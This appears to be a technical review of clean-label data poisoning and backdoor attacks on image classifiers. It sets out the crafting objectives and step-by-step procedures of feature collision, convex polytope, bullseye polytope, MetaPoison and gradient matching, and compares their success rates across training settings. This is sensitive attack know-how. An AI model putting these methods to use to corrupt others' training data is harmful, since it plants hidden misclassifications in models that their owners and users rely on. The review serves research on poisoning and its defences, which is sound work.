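# Do clean-label poisons survive changes in the victim's training settings and data augmentation?

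## Clean-label poisons and the training choices they meet

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the examples so that a model someone else trains on them makes a mistake the attacker chose. A crude attacker changes the labels, for example by labeling a photograph of a bird "dog", and anyone who looks through the data can catch it. A clean-label attacker instead changes a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person still sees a dog and the label "dog" stays correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named this kind of attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They also noted that it is practical because the attacker doesn't need to control the labeling and can put the images on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them.

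In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) attacked neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose training set holds 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, including 5,000 of dogs. They altered 500 of the dog photographs, chose one photograph of a bird from the separate test set, and trained new networks on the full training set, including the altered photographs. They did this for ten birds, with six networks per bird, and a majority of the 60 networks classified their bird as a dog. Accuracy on the other test images hardly changed.

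The bird is the target of the attack, the 500 dogs are the poisons, and each newly trained network is a victim, as is the person who trains it. The poison budget is the share of the training set the attacker may alter, here 1%. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues set ε to 8 and also allowed a slight recolouring. Neither measure is perfect. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) held the budget at 1%, changed only the size of the training set, and found that success rates changed with no consistent trend. They also found that some earlier attacks, with a loose bound or none, had distorted their supposedly clean images beyond recognition.

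### Two nested problems

Write $x_t$ for the bird, $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the label "dog", and $F(x,\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$. The loss $\mathcal L$ is a number that is small when the output agrees with a label. There are $N$ = 50,000 training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker adds a change $\Delta_i$ to the first $P$ = 500. The attack is then two minimisations, one inside the other:

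$$\text{outer:}\quad \min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x_t,\theta^*(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$$\text{inner:}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal C$ allows no pixel to change by more than ε and requires $\Delta_i=0$ for every image outside the 500. The quantity in the outer line is the adversarial loss, the victim's loss on the bird when it is labeled "dog". *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in this form. The bird appears only in the outer line and the poisons only in the inner one, so the attacker can affect how the bird is classified only through $\theta^*$, the weights that the victim's training produces.

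As it stands the inner line contains no learning rate and no batch size. It treats training as if it simply found the minimum. A deep network has a great many sets of weights that fit its training data, though, and in one set of runs by Huang and colleagues the clean and the poisoned networks alike reached perfect training accuracy after about 50 of 200 passes through the data. Which of the well-fitting weights a victim ends up with depends on how it got there. So the inner problem is better written as what the victim does, which is to start from some weights $\theta_0$ and take many small steps:

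$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta_k\,U(g_k,g_{k-1},\dots)$$

$$g_k=\frac1B\sum_{i\in S_k}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L\big(F(a_{k,i}(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta_k),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\theta_k$$

The learning rate $\eta_k$ scales the length of each step, and victims usually cut it by a factor of ten at a few fixed points in training. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples in the batch $S_k$, whose gradients the victim averages before each step. That average estimates the gradient over the full training set with noise whose variance falls as $1/B$, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* explains. With a 1% budget, a batch of 128 contains about 1.3 poisoned dogs on average.

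The optimiser $U$ is the rule that turns gradients into a step. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the latest gradient as it is. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients, and Adam also rescales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weight decay, with strength $\lambda$, pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. It is a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two other measures act on the gradient directly. Clipping caps its length, and gradient noise adds random numbers to it.

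Augmentation, $a_{k,i}$ in the formula, is a random alteration that the victim applies to an image each time it is used in training. Standard augmentation shifts the image by a few pixels (a random crop) and mirrors it half the time. Mixing augmentation combines several training images. Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one onto another. Both mix the labels in the same proportion as the images, so $y_i$ changes too.

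The initialisation $\theta_0$ separates two kinds of victim. A victim that trains from scratch draws $\theta_0$ at random and learns every weight. A victim that fine-tunes takes $\theta_0$ from a pre-trained model, often a public one, and adapts it to a new task. In the narrowest kind of fine-tuning, the victim freezes all layers but the last, so an attacker with a copy of the public model already has nearly all of the victim's final weights. The "end-to-end" victims of Shafahi and colleagues also fine-tune, despite the name, because they start from pre-trained weights, although they update every layer.

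Three groups that trained victims from scratch on CIFAR-10 used quite different settings, all within ordinary practice. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the names in the first row are standard image networks.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 6-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, VGG11, MobileNetV2 |
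| Optimiser | SGD | SGD, momentum 0.9 | SGD, momentum 0.9 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tenfold cuts at epochs | 100, 150 | 14, 24, 35 | 100, 150 |
| Total epochs | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Batch size | 125 | 128 | 128 |
| Weight decay | none | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Augmentation | none | crops and flips | crops and flips |

### What the attacker knows

The attacker knows the target image and chooses which images to use as poisons and how to alter them, but controls nothing afterwards, including the labels, the batches and the test image. Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows about the victim's training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers into white-box (full knowledge, including the training settings), black-box (little or none) and grey-box (anything in between).

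*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes a white-box attacker who knows the weights at every step of training. It also keeps each poison in the same place in the same batch as the original example. These assumptions suit a worst-case guarantee, but an outsider is unlikely to have such knowledge. *Diversity Matters* (2026), which studies attacks that do change labels, assumes the attacker doesn't know the architecture, optimiser, initialisation or training procedure. Geiping and colleagues assume an attacker between these two, who knows the architecture but not the initialisation, the batches or the augmentation.

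An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the victim's training setup has to guess it. They train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and use it to compute the changes $\Delta_i$, a step called crafting. Published methods only approximate the nested problem, because solving it exactly for a deep network would require differentiating through an entire training run, even if the attacker guessed perfectly. Feature collision gives the poisons nearly the same internal representation as the target, MetaPoison simulates a few training steps on many surrogates, and gradient matching makes the poisons push the weights in a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. These methods date from 2018 to 2020 but are still used as test cases. *SAGE* (2026), a technique for cleaning poisoned data, uses feature collision, a later variant of it, and gradient matching as its representative clean-label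 attacks.

A training mismatch is any difference between the training settings assumed when the poisons are crafted and those the victim uses. There is some reason to expect a mismatch to weaken the attack. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, compare a successful attack to gerrymandering, in that the network's boundary between classes bends erratically around the target without changing how nearby inputs are classified. A change in training that smooths the boundary could undo this bend, but how often that happens has to be tested by experiment.

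### One set of poisons, many outcomes

Two victims trained with identical settings on identical data still end up with different weights, because the starting weights, the order of the images, and each crop and flip are random. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Overall accuracy was very steady, with a mean of 94.42% and a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but the results for some individual images changed from run to run. One test image was classified correctly in only 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. This variation matters for a targeted attack because its success depends on the label the network gives one image.

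Knowing part of the randomness would not help an attacker much. Jordan replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights is enough to produce the full disagreement between runs, though the effect depended on how long training lasted. Language models behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initialisation and the data order varied, and still 0.0076 and 0.0072 when only one of them did. Each figure comes from five models.

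Huang and colleagues measured the same thing with poisons in the data. They crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images to target one bird image, and trained 300 victims on each set. Their adversarial loss is negative exactly when the victim classifies the bird as a dog. The six distributions of that loss were nearly identical, so the crafting was stable. Each distribution was centred near zero, so roughly half of the victims trained on the same poisons with the same settings classified the bird as a dog.

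The attacker's real objective is therefore an average over random draws. If $s$ stands for the victim's settings and $\omega$ for everything random in one training run, the outer problem becomes

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_{\omega}\Big[\mathcal L\big(F(x_t,\theta(\Delta;s,\omega)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

and the success rate is the probability, over $\omega$, that the victim gives the target the attacker's label. Huang and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues count only that label as a success, and for good reason. Unpoisoned networks got Jordan's harder image wrong in nearly two runs out of three, so an attacker who counted any error could claim a high rate on it without poisoning anything.

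Researchers estimate the success rate by training a finite number of victims. If they train $N$ independently and a share $\hat p$ of the attacks succeed, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N}$$

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/100}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points, with 100 trials and $\sqrt{0.25/20}\approx0.11$, or about 11 points, with 20. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors each way, so it runs from 40% to 60% with 100 trials and from 28% to 72% with 20. The difference between two rates near 50% is less certain because both rates have error. Its standard error is about 7 points with 100 trials each and about 16 points with 20 each. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 100 trials as a compromise, since every trial requires training a classifier again. Borgnia and colleagues used 20 per condition when they tested augmentation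 as a defence against targeted attacks. With 20 trials per condition, a fall from 60% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that each trial draws a fresh target, as in both of those studies. Some targets are much easier to attack than others, so several victims trained against one target are not independent evidence. Geiping and colleagues trained eight victims for each of ten targets and computed the standard error from the ten averages. For one attack on a small convolutional network, they reported a success rate of 86.25% with a standard error of 9.43 points. Treating the 80 victims as independent would have given a standard error of about 4 points.

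### One target, a trigger, or general damage

The attacks described so far are targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to mislabel one unaltered image. Other attackers keep the same inner problem but replace the outer one.

In a backdoor attack the planted behaviour depends on a trigger, a pattern such as a small patch that the attacker adds to an image at test time. The attacker wants the label $y_{\text{target}}$ for any image that carries the trigger $T$. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) writes the quantity to minimise as

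$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal L(F(x\oplus T),\,y_{\text{target}})\big]$$

where $x\oplus T$ is the image with the trigger added. The attacker must be able to alter inputs after deployment, a power that targeted poisoning does not require. In exchange they need not decide beforehand which image to attack.

The third goal is general damage, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The attacker tries to maximize the average loss on ordinary test images. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classes such attacks as untargeted. A victim who checks accuracy before deployment will usually notice the harm. General damage is also hard to cause with few poisons. When Huang and colleagues used their method for this, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that a loss taken over many images puts too many constraints on the poisons.

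How much a single training run can show depends on the attacker's goal. In targeted poisoning, each victim network gives only one yes-or-no result, so estimating a success rate takes dozens of victims. A single backdoored victim can be tested on thousands of images with the trigger added. If the goal is general damage, one victim can be scored on the whole test set, where accuracy varies little between clean runs. A 50% success rate therefore means that a targeted attack worked on half of the trained networks, but for a backdoor it can mean that the attack worked on half of the images shown to a single network.

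## Why poisons built on fixed features fail under other training settings

In an image classifier, all layers but the last form a feature extractor, $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of those features. An attacker who knows $\phi$, and knows that the victim won't change it, can skip most of the nested problem. They only have to place the poisons in feature space so that a boundary that fits the poisons also puts the target on the wrong side. Feature collision and convex polytope both take this shortcut, and they usually fail when the victim's features differ from the ones the attacker used.

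### Feature collision

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a fish, $x_t$, to be labeled "dog". They take an ordinary dog photograph $x_b$, the base image, and look for a poison $x_p$ that resembles the base in its pixels and the target in its features:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base. The computation starts from the base image and alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to the fish's and pulling the pixels part of the way back towards the original dog. The finished poison still looks like a dog and is correctly labeled "dog", but its features are nearly those of the fish. A victim who trains only the last layer has to move the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too.

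Shafahi and colleagues tried this on InceptionV3, a public network pre-trained on a large photograph collection. For each of 1,099 test images, they retrained the last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and a single poison. Every target received the attacker's label, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The attack never failed partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison.

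Most of the boundary's movement happened in the first epoch, which Shafahi and colleagues took as a sign that the attack might work even if the victim retrained with poor settings. That is plausible as long as the feature extractor stays frozen, because fitting one linear layer is an easy optimisation problem and the attacker needs little more than for that layer to fit the poison closely.

The same attack failed when the victim could also train the other layers. Shafahi and colleagues took a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and retrained it for ten epochs with one poisoned frog whose features matched an airplane's. The early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of the frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were and the decision boundary hardly moved. A collision exploits flaws in the early layers, and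 training on a correctly labeled poison corrects those flaws. The learning rate was only 0.0000185, so small updates were enough to undo the collision.

To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. This made it hard for training to find features that separated the target from all 50 poisons, so the target moved into the wrong class with them. The attack worked in about 60% of 30 trials with a bird as the target and dogs as poisons. With airplanes as targets and frogs as poisons, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified least confidently. The attack needed all of the optimised pixels, the variety of base images and the blended target.

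### Convex polytope

An attacker who does not have the victim's weights must craft on surrogates, and two networks trained on the same photographs give them different features. Feature collision copes badly with this because it asks the poison to match hundreds or thousands of feature values at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, looked for a weaker requirement that would still change the target's label. They proved that these two statements are equivalent:

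- Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the label "ship" also gives the target the label "ship".
- The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one.

One direction of the proof follows from convexity. The region that a linear classifier labels "ship" has flat boundaries and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. The weighted averages of the poisons form the convex polytope that gives the attack its name. If all the poisons lie in the "ship" region, so does any target inside this polytope, even if no single poison is close to it.

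With $k$ poisons and $m$ surrogate extractors $\phi^{(i)}$, the attacker minimises the distance between the target and a weighted average of the poisons, on all the surrogates together:

$$\min_{c,\;x_p}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}\,\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{with}\quad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}=1,\qquad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

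The weights $c^{(i)}$ may differ between surrogates, so the target can lie in a different part of the polytope in each network. Crafting alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the poisons' pixels. After each gradient step, any pixel change larger than ε is cut back to ε. Zhu and colleagues also used dropout, switching off a random subset of neurons in each surrogate at every step, which gave them many slightly different extractors without using more memory.

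Bullseye polytope, a later variant, puts the target in the middle of the polytope. It fixes every weight at $1/k$, so that the average of the poisons' features matches the target's features. A target in the middle can shift in any direction and stay inside, whereas one on the edge may fall outside in a slightly different network.

The guarantee has two conditions, and a change in training can break either. First, the target must lie inside the polytope in the victim's feature space, and it may not if the victim's feature extractor differs from the surrogates'. Second, the victim must assign every poison the label it has in the training data, which may not happen if regularisation or augmentation keeps the victim from fitting that data closely. Zhu and colleagues assumed a close fit, arguing that a rational victim will usually overfit because accuracy on new images often keeps improving after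 the training loss has levelled off. They also chose training settings that made their victims overfit.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their victims on 500 images, including five poisoned ships, and used 50 frogs as targets. With ε at 25.5 and only the last layer retrained, convex polytope succeeded in about half the cases or more against most architectures, while feature collision never passed 50%. When the victims updated all their layers, convex polytope almost always failed. It never succeeded against ResNet-50, although the surrogates included that architecture. They then applied the objective at several depths of the network at once, and success rose above 60% on every architecture they had used in crafting. Transfer to GoogLeNet, which they had not used, remained very difficult. The victims that updated all their layers also started from pre-trained weights and used a small learning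 rate, 0.0001.

### What the benchmark measured

The original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope left out data augmentation, which was ordinary practice, and trained the victims with Adam, although SGD with momentum was the usual choice for image networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the published experiments for these two attacks and two backdoor attacks, then changed the conditions.

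Each figure comes from 100 trials. Each trial used one of ten trained copies of the network, with the target, the poisons' class and the base images drawn at random. The original studies had mostly used a few fixed pairs of classes. The choice of pair matters somewhat. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with the original airplane target and frog poisons, compared with 92% over random pairs.

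The clean-label backdoor perturbs images to make them hard for a network to recognise, then adds a small patch as the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor is related to feature collision. Its poisons carry no patch, but their features match those of patched images.

| Attack | What the victim trains on the poisoned data | Baseline | Adam, normalisation and augmentation | SGD, normalisation and augmentation |
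|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | all layers, from pre-trained weights | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | last layer | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | all layers, from scratch | 86% | not reported | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer | 69% | not reported | 11% |

Normalisation rescales the colour channels to a standard range, and augmentation here means random crops and flips. Two entries are uncertain. For convex polytope under SGD, the main text gives 19.09% but the appendix table gives 12%, and 19.09% cannot be a count out of 100 trials. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the appendix table gives a baseline of 69%, but other comparisons in the appendix imply 59%. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the results.

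Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their convex polytope results support this, since the success rate fell from 37% under Adam to either 12% or 19% under SGD, a drop too large to be chance. For feature collision, the rate was nine points higher under SGD, but the standard error of the difference was about seven points, so the experiment can't show which optimiser makes poisoning harder. They also never changed the optimiser alone from the baseline. They added normalisation, crops and flips together, and switched to SGD in addition to those changes.

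### Harder models and wrong guesses

For the three attacks that start from a pre-trained network, the new settings applied to the pre-training, before any poison entered the data. How to read the results therefore depends on whether Schwarzschild and colleagues reused the old poisons or crafted new ones on the new networks, which they don't specify. They probably crafted new ones, because in their baselines they crafted and tested poisons on the same pre-trained network, and they mention reusing poisons only in a separate test on unfamiliar architectures. If so, the attacker knew the augmented extractor exactly, and the drops in the table would mean that networks pre-trained with augmentation are harder to poison even when there is no training mismatch.

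A loss of training accuracy, which is a rough sign that a network overfits less, cannot explain why the attacks succeed less often against networks trained with augmentation. ResNet-18 reached 100.00% accuracy on its training images without augmentation and 99.99% with it, yet convex polytope's success rate fell from 88% to 12%. AlexNet trained with SGD and augmentation reached 98.77%, nearly as high as without augmentation, but feature collision succeeded only 51% of the time. Training accuracy did drop for AlexNet trained with Adam, from 99.99% without augmentation to 90.35% with it, and feature collision became far less successful. The appendix lists no ResNet-18 trained with Adam, so the 37% success rate cannot be compared with a training accuracy.

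The victim in that experiment trained only a linear layer on 500 images with 512 features each, so it could fit every poison regardless of the pre-training. If it did, then by the theorem behind convex polytope, the attack could fail only because the target lay outside the polytope. Augmentation raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%. Its better features may respond less to small changes in the pixels, which would leave the attacker less room to move the poisons, but the benchmark didn't measure this directly.

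When the training set is large, an attack's success probably does depend on how well the victim model can fit the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000 while keeping the poisons at 1% of it. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, as one would expect if a linear layer could fit five poisons among 500 images but not 500 among 50,000. Feature collision, whose victims could adjust every layer, rose from 46% to 78%.

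The test on unfamiliar architectures did use the old poisons, so it measures the effect of a wrong guess. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of an AlexNet, and convex polytope's fell from 88% to 16% when the victim was a MobileNetV2 instead of a ResNet-18. But guessing the wrong architecture is a larger error than guessing the wrong learning rate. An earlier version of the benchmark included a milder, grey-box test, which ordinarily means that the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. With a frozen extractor and 250 poisons among 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time when the attacker had the victim's extractor, 27% in the grey-box test and 17% on other architectures. Most of the drop occurred when the weights became unknown, and even victims trained with identical settings end up with different weights.

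Schwarzschild and colleagues also proposed a standard transfer test, which sets ε to 8 for every attack. The victim pre-trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, using SGD, crops and flips. It then freezes the extractor and trains a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the attacker knew the extractor, feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials, convex polytope in 33% and bullseye polytope in 85%. On two architectures the attacker had not seen, the success rates were 7%, 7% and 8.5%. Augmentation and SGD therefore did little to stop bullseye polytope when the attacker knew the victim's features, but even this attack, the strongest of the three, rarely worked without them.

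More recent results from *SAGE* are consistent with these findings when the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor. *SAGE* tested feature collision and bullseye polytope against an undefended ResNet-18, with 20 trials per condition. As ε rose from 8 to 16 to 22, feature collision succeeded in 15%, 25% and 35% of trials, and bullseye polytope in 100%, 100% and 95%.

### Victims that train from scratch

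A victim that trains from scratch has no fixed feature extractor for the attacker to copy. In the benchmark's test of this case, the attacker had access to a ResNet-18 and crafted 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Each victim trained with SGD and augmented the data with crops and flips. Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues, was the only method with much success.

| Attack | Reported average | VGG11 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
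|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | 26.00% | 8% | 25% | 45% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.67% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.33% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Feature collision | 1.33% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1.00% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Convex polytope | 0.67% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The three hidden-trigger results average 1.67%, so the reported figure seems to contain an error. Geiping and colleagues later reported averages between 29.67% and 40.67% for their attack on this benchmark. *SAGE* reports 75% for gradient matching against ResNet-18 at the same ε of 8, and 95% and 100% at the looser bounds. With twenty trials, the 75% has a standard error of about ten points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from the benchmark's 45%. Evidently, the same attack on the same architecture can produce quite different results in laboratories that follow the same protocol.

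The near-zero scores of the feature-based attacks can't be attributed to augmentation, because this test had no unaugmented victims for comparison and random starting weights already remove the fixed features that those attacks rely on. The clean-label backdoor offers a better comparison, because its baseline victims also trained from scratch. Its score fell from 86% to 1% when victims adopted normalisation, augmentation and SGD in the training run that used the poisons. But this attack depends on a three-by-three-pixel patch in the lower right-hand corner. A flip moves the patch to the other side, and a crop can push it out of the image, so the result may be weak evidence about poisons whose changes cover the whole image.

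The rule that feature-based poisons fail against networks trained from scratch also has an exception. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained VGG16 networks from scratch with 250 poisons among 100,000 images. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, compared with 32% for Witches' Brew. *SAGE* reported a 30% success rate for bullseye polytope in a similar experiment with 20 trials. Each TinyImageNet class has only 500 training images, so the attacker altered half of the class that supplied the poisons, compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 test. The networks were also much less accurate, at about 59% on clean test images. Either difference could make it easier to get a target misclassified, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

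### Easy and hard targets

Schwarzschild and colleagues left the victim's training unchanged and mirrored the target image at test time. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 40%. This matters to an attacker who wants to hide a physical object that cameras will see from many angles, but it does not show what happens when the victim flips images during training.

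Even with the exact image, some targets are far easier than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching on 100 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each photograph misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight ResNet-18 victims from scratch for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely. All eight victims gave the attacker's label in 58.67% of combinations, while the success rate was below 40% in 17.44%.

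Much of this variation can be predicted from clean training. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks without poisons and recorded how often each test image received its correct label across every epoch of every run. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes that these networks had classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they had classified correctly least often. Part of the 93.83% can be explained without the poison. Across all ten classes, a clean network gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label. Xu and colleagues removed those cases from a later analysis but do not mention removing them from this one.

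Their test with frozen features avoids most of that problem, because they kept only targets that all 100 clean runs classified correctly at the end. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the most consistent targets and 28.4% of the least consistent. For bullseye polytope, the rates were 49.8% and 94.7%. But the score only weakly predicted the success of gradient matching among 200 randomly chosen airplanes (correlation −0.14), and it did not predict success reliably on TinyImageNet.

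This variation affects any comparison between training settings. If the targets are easier in one setting than in another, the difference can look like an effect of the learning rate or the augmentation. A fair comparison therefore uses the same targets in both settings or a large random sample for each. A large poison budget can also hide a real effect. With dogs as targets and 1% of the data poisoned, gradient matching succeeded on 96% of the most consistently classified images and 99% of the least consistent. When Xu and colleagues cut the budget to 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%.

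## Crafting against many simulated training runs

When a victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to craft poisons against. MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, instead tackles the nested problem. The attacker trains surrogate models, simulates a few steps of training on the poisoned data, and adjusts the poisons' pixels so that those steps lower the adversarial loss. The attacker repeats this on many surrogates at different stages of training so that the poisons don't depend on any one run.

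### Looking two steps ahead

Write $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\Delta,\theta)$ for the average loss on training data that includes the poisons, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss. Starting from a surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$, the attacker takes two ordinary SGD steps and then changes the pixels:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\Delta,\theta_0)$$

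$$\theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\Delta,\theta_1)$$

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal C}\big(\Delta-\beta\,\nabla_\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate of the simulated training, $\beta$ sets how far the pixels move, and $\Pi_{\mathcal C}$ cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. The target image appears only in the last line. The poisons affect it through both steps, so the chain rule gives two terms:

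$$\nabla_\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)=-\eta\,\big[\,C_1\,g+C_0\,(I-\eta H_1)\,g\,\big],\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The matrix $C_k$ describes how a change in the pixels alters the training gradient at $\theta_k$, and $H_1$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta_1$. The term with $C_1$ changes the pixels so that the second step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. The term with $C_0$ does the same for the first step, with a correction for how the second step alters the first step's effect.

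The attacker's guess at the learning rate scales the whole gradient, but this matters little because Huang and colleagues update the pixels with Adam, which undoes such scaling. The guess also affects the correction term and the positions of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and a wrong guess can do some harm through these.

Two training steps have little effect by themselves. In one test, with frogs as poisons, an airplane as the target and a 10% budget, the surrogates' average adversarial loss after the two steps fell from about 9 to about 4 over the first 25 updates of the poisons, then levelled off. It never fell below zero, where a network gives the attacker's label. Yet Huang and colleagues also trained 20 new victims on poisons from various stages of crafting, and the success rate kept rising up to 200 updates. A victim takes 80,000 steps in 200 epochs, so small effects in the same direction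 add up. An attacker therefore can't judge the poisons' strength from the surrogates' loss alone.

### Averaging over runs

Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate overfit to that network's weights at that epoch and fail to steer newly initialised networks. They therefore craft on 24 surrogates at once:

1. Train 24 networks from different random weights and stop them one epoch apart, so that the youngest is untrained and the oldest has had 23 epochs.
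2. Copy each network's weights, take two SGD steps on batches that include poisons, and record the adversarial loss. Repeat with new batches until every training image has had a turn.
3. Average the losses over the 24 networks, differentiate back to the pixels, and update the poisons.
4. Discard the copies and train each original network for one more epoch on clean data. Restart any network that has finished its run from new random weights.

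The attacker goes through steps 2 to 4 sixty times. With $\theta_2^{(m)}$ for the weights of surrogate $m$ after its two simulated steps, each update is

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal C}\Big(\Delta-\frac{\beta}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24}\nabla_\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_2^{(m)}\big)\Big)$$

Averaging over 24 surrogates helps because each surrogate's pixel gradient combines a part that all networks share with a part specific to that network at that moment. Averaging preserves the shared part. If the specific parts are roughly independent, their average is only about a fifth as large as a single one, because $1/\sqrt{24}\approx0.2$. With one fixed network, the specific part is much the same at every update, so it accumulates in the pixels and uses up part of the maximum change, ε, allowed for each pixel.

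About one surrogate finishes its run at each update and restarts from a new initialisation, so sixty updates draw on roughly 80 different initialisations. The spread over epochs also matters, because a victim trains on the poisons in every epoch, and a poison that worked only on half-trained networks would have little effect in most of them. Together, the surrogates give a sample estimate of the average over $\omega$ that the attacker wants to minimise.

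The simulation differs from a victim's training even when all the settings match. Surrogates restart after about 24 epochs at a constant learning rate, whereas victims train for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate twice. The surrogates also train on clean data, while the poisons gradually move a victim's weights away from those of a clean run. In an earlier version of the work, Huang and colleagues tried training the surrogates on poisoned data, but clean data gave better poisons.

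The attack worked despite these gaps. In 72 victims trained with a 5% poison budget, the adversarial loss on one bird image fell below zero and levelled off at around −6, while in 72 networks trained on clean data it rose to about 12. With a 0.5% budget, it stayed near zero for the rest of training. The late epochs, which the surrogates never reach, did not remove the poisons' effect.

### Results and cost

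With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Huang and colleagues reported success rates between 40% and 90% on every architecture and pair of classes in their main experiments. They also tried feature collision against victims trained from scratch, and it never succeeded. MetaPoison outperformed feature collision on fine-tuned victims too. About 25 poisons among 50,000 images gave a 100% success rate, without the faint copy of the target that feature collision had needed.

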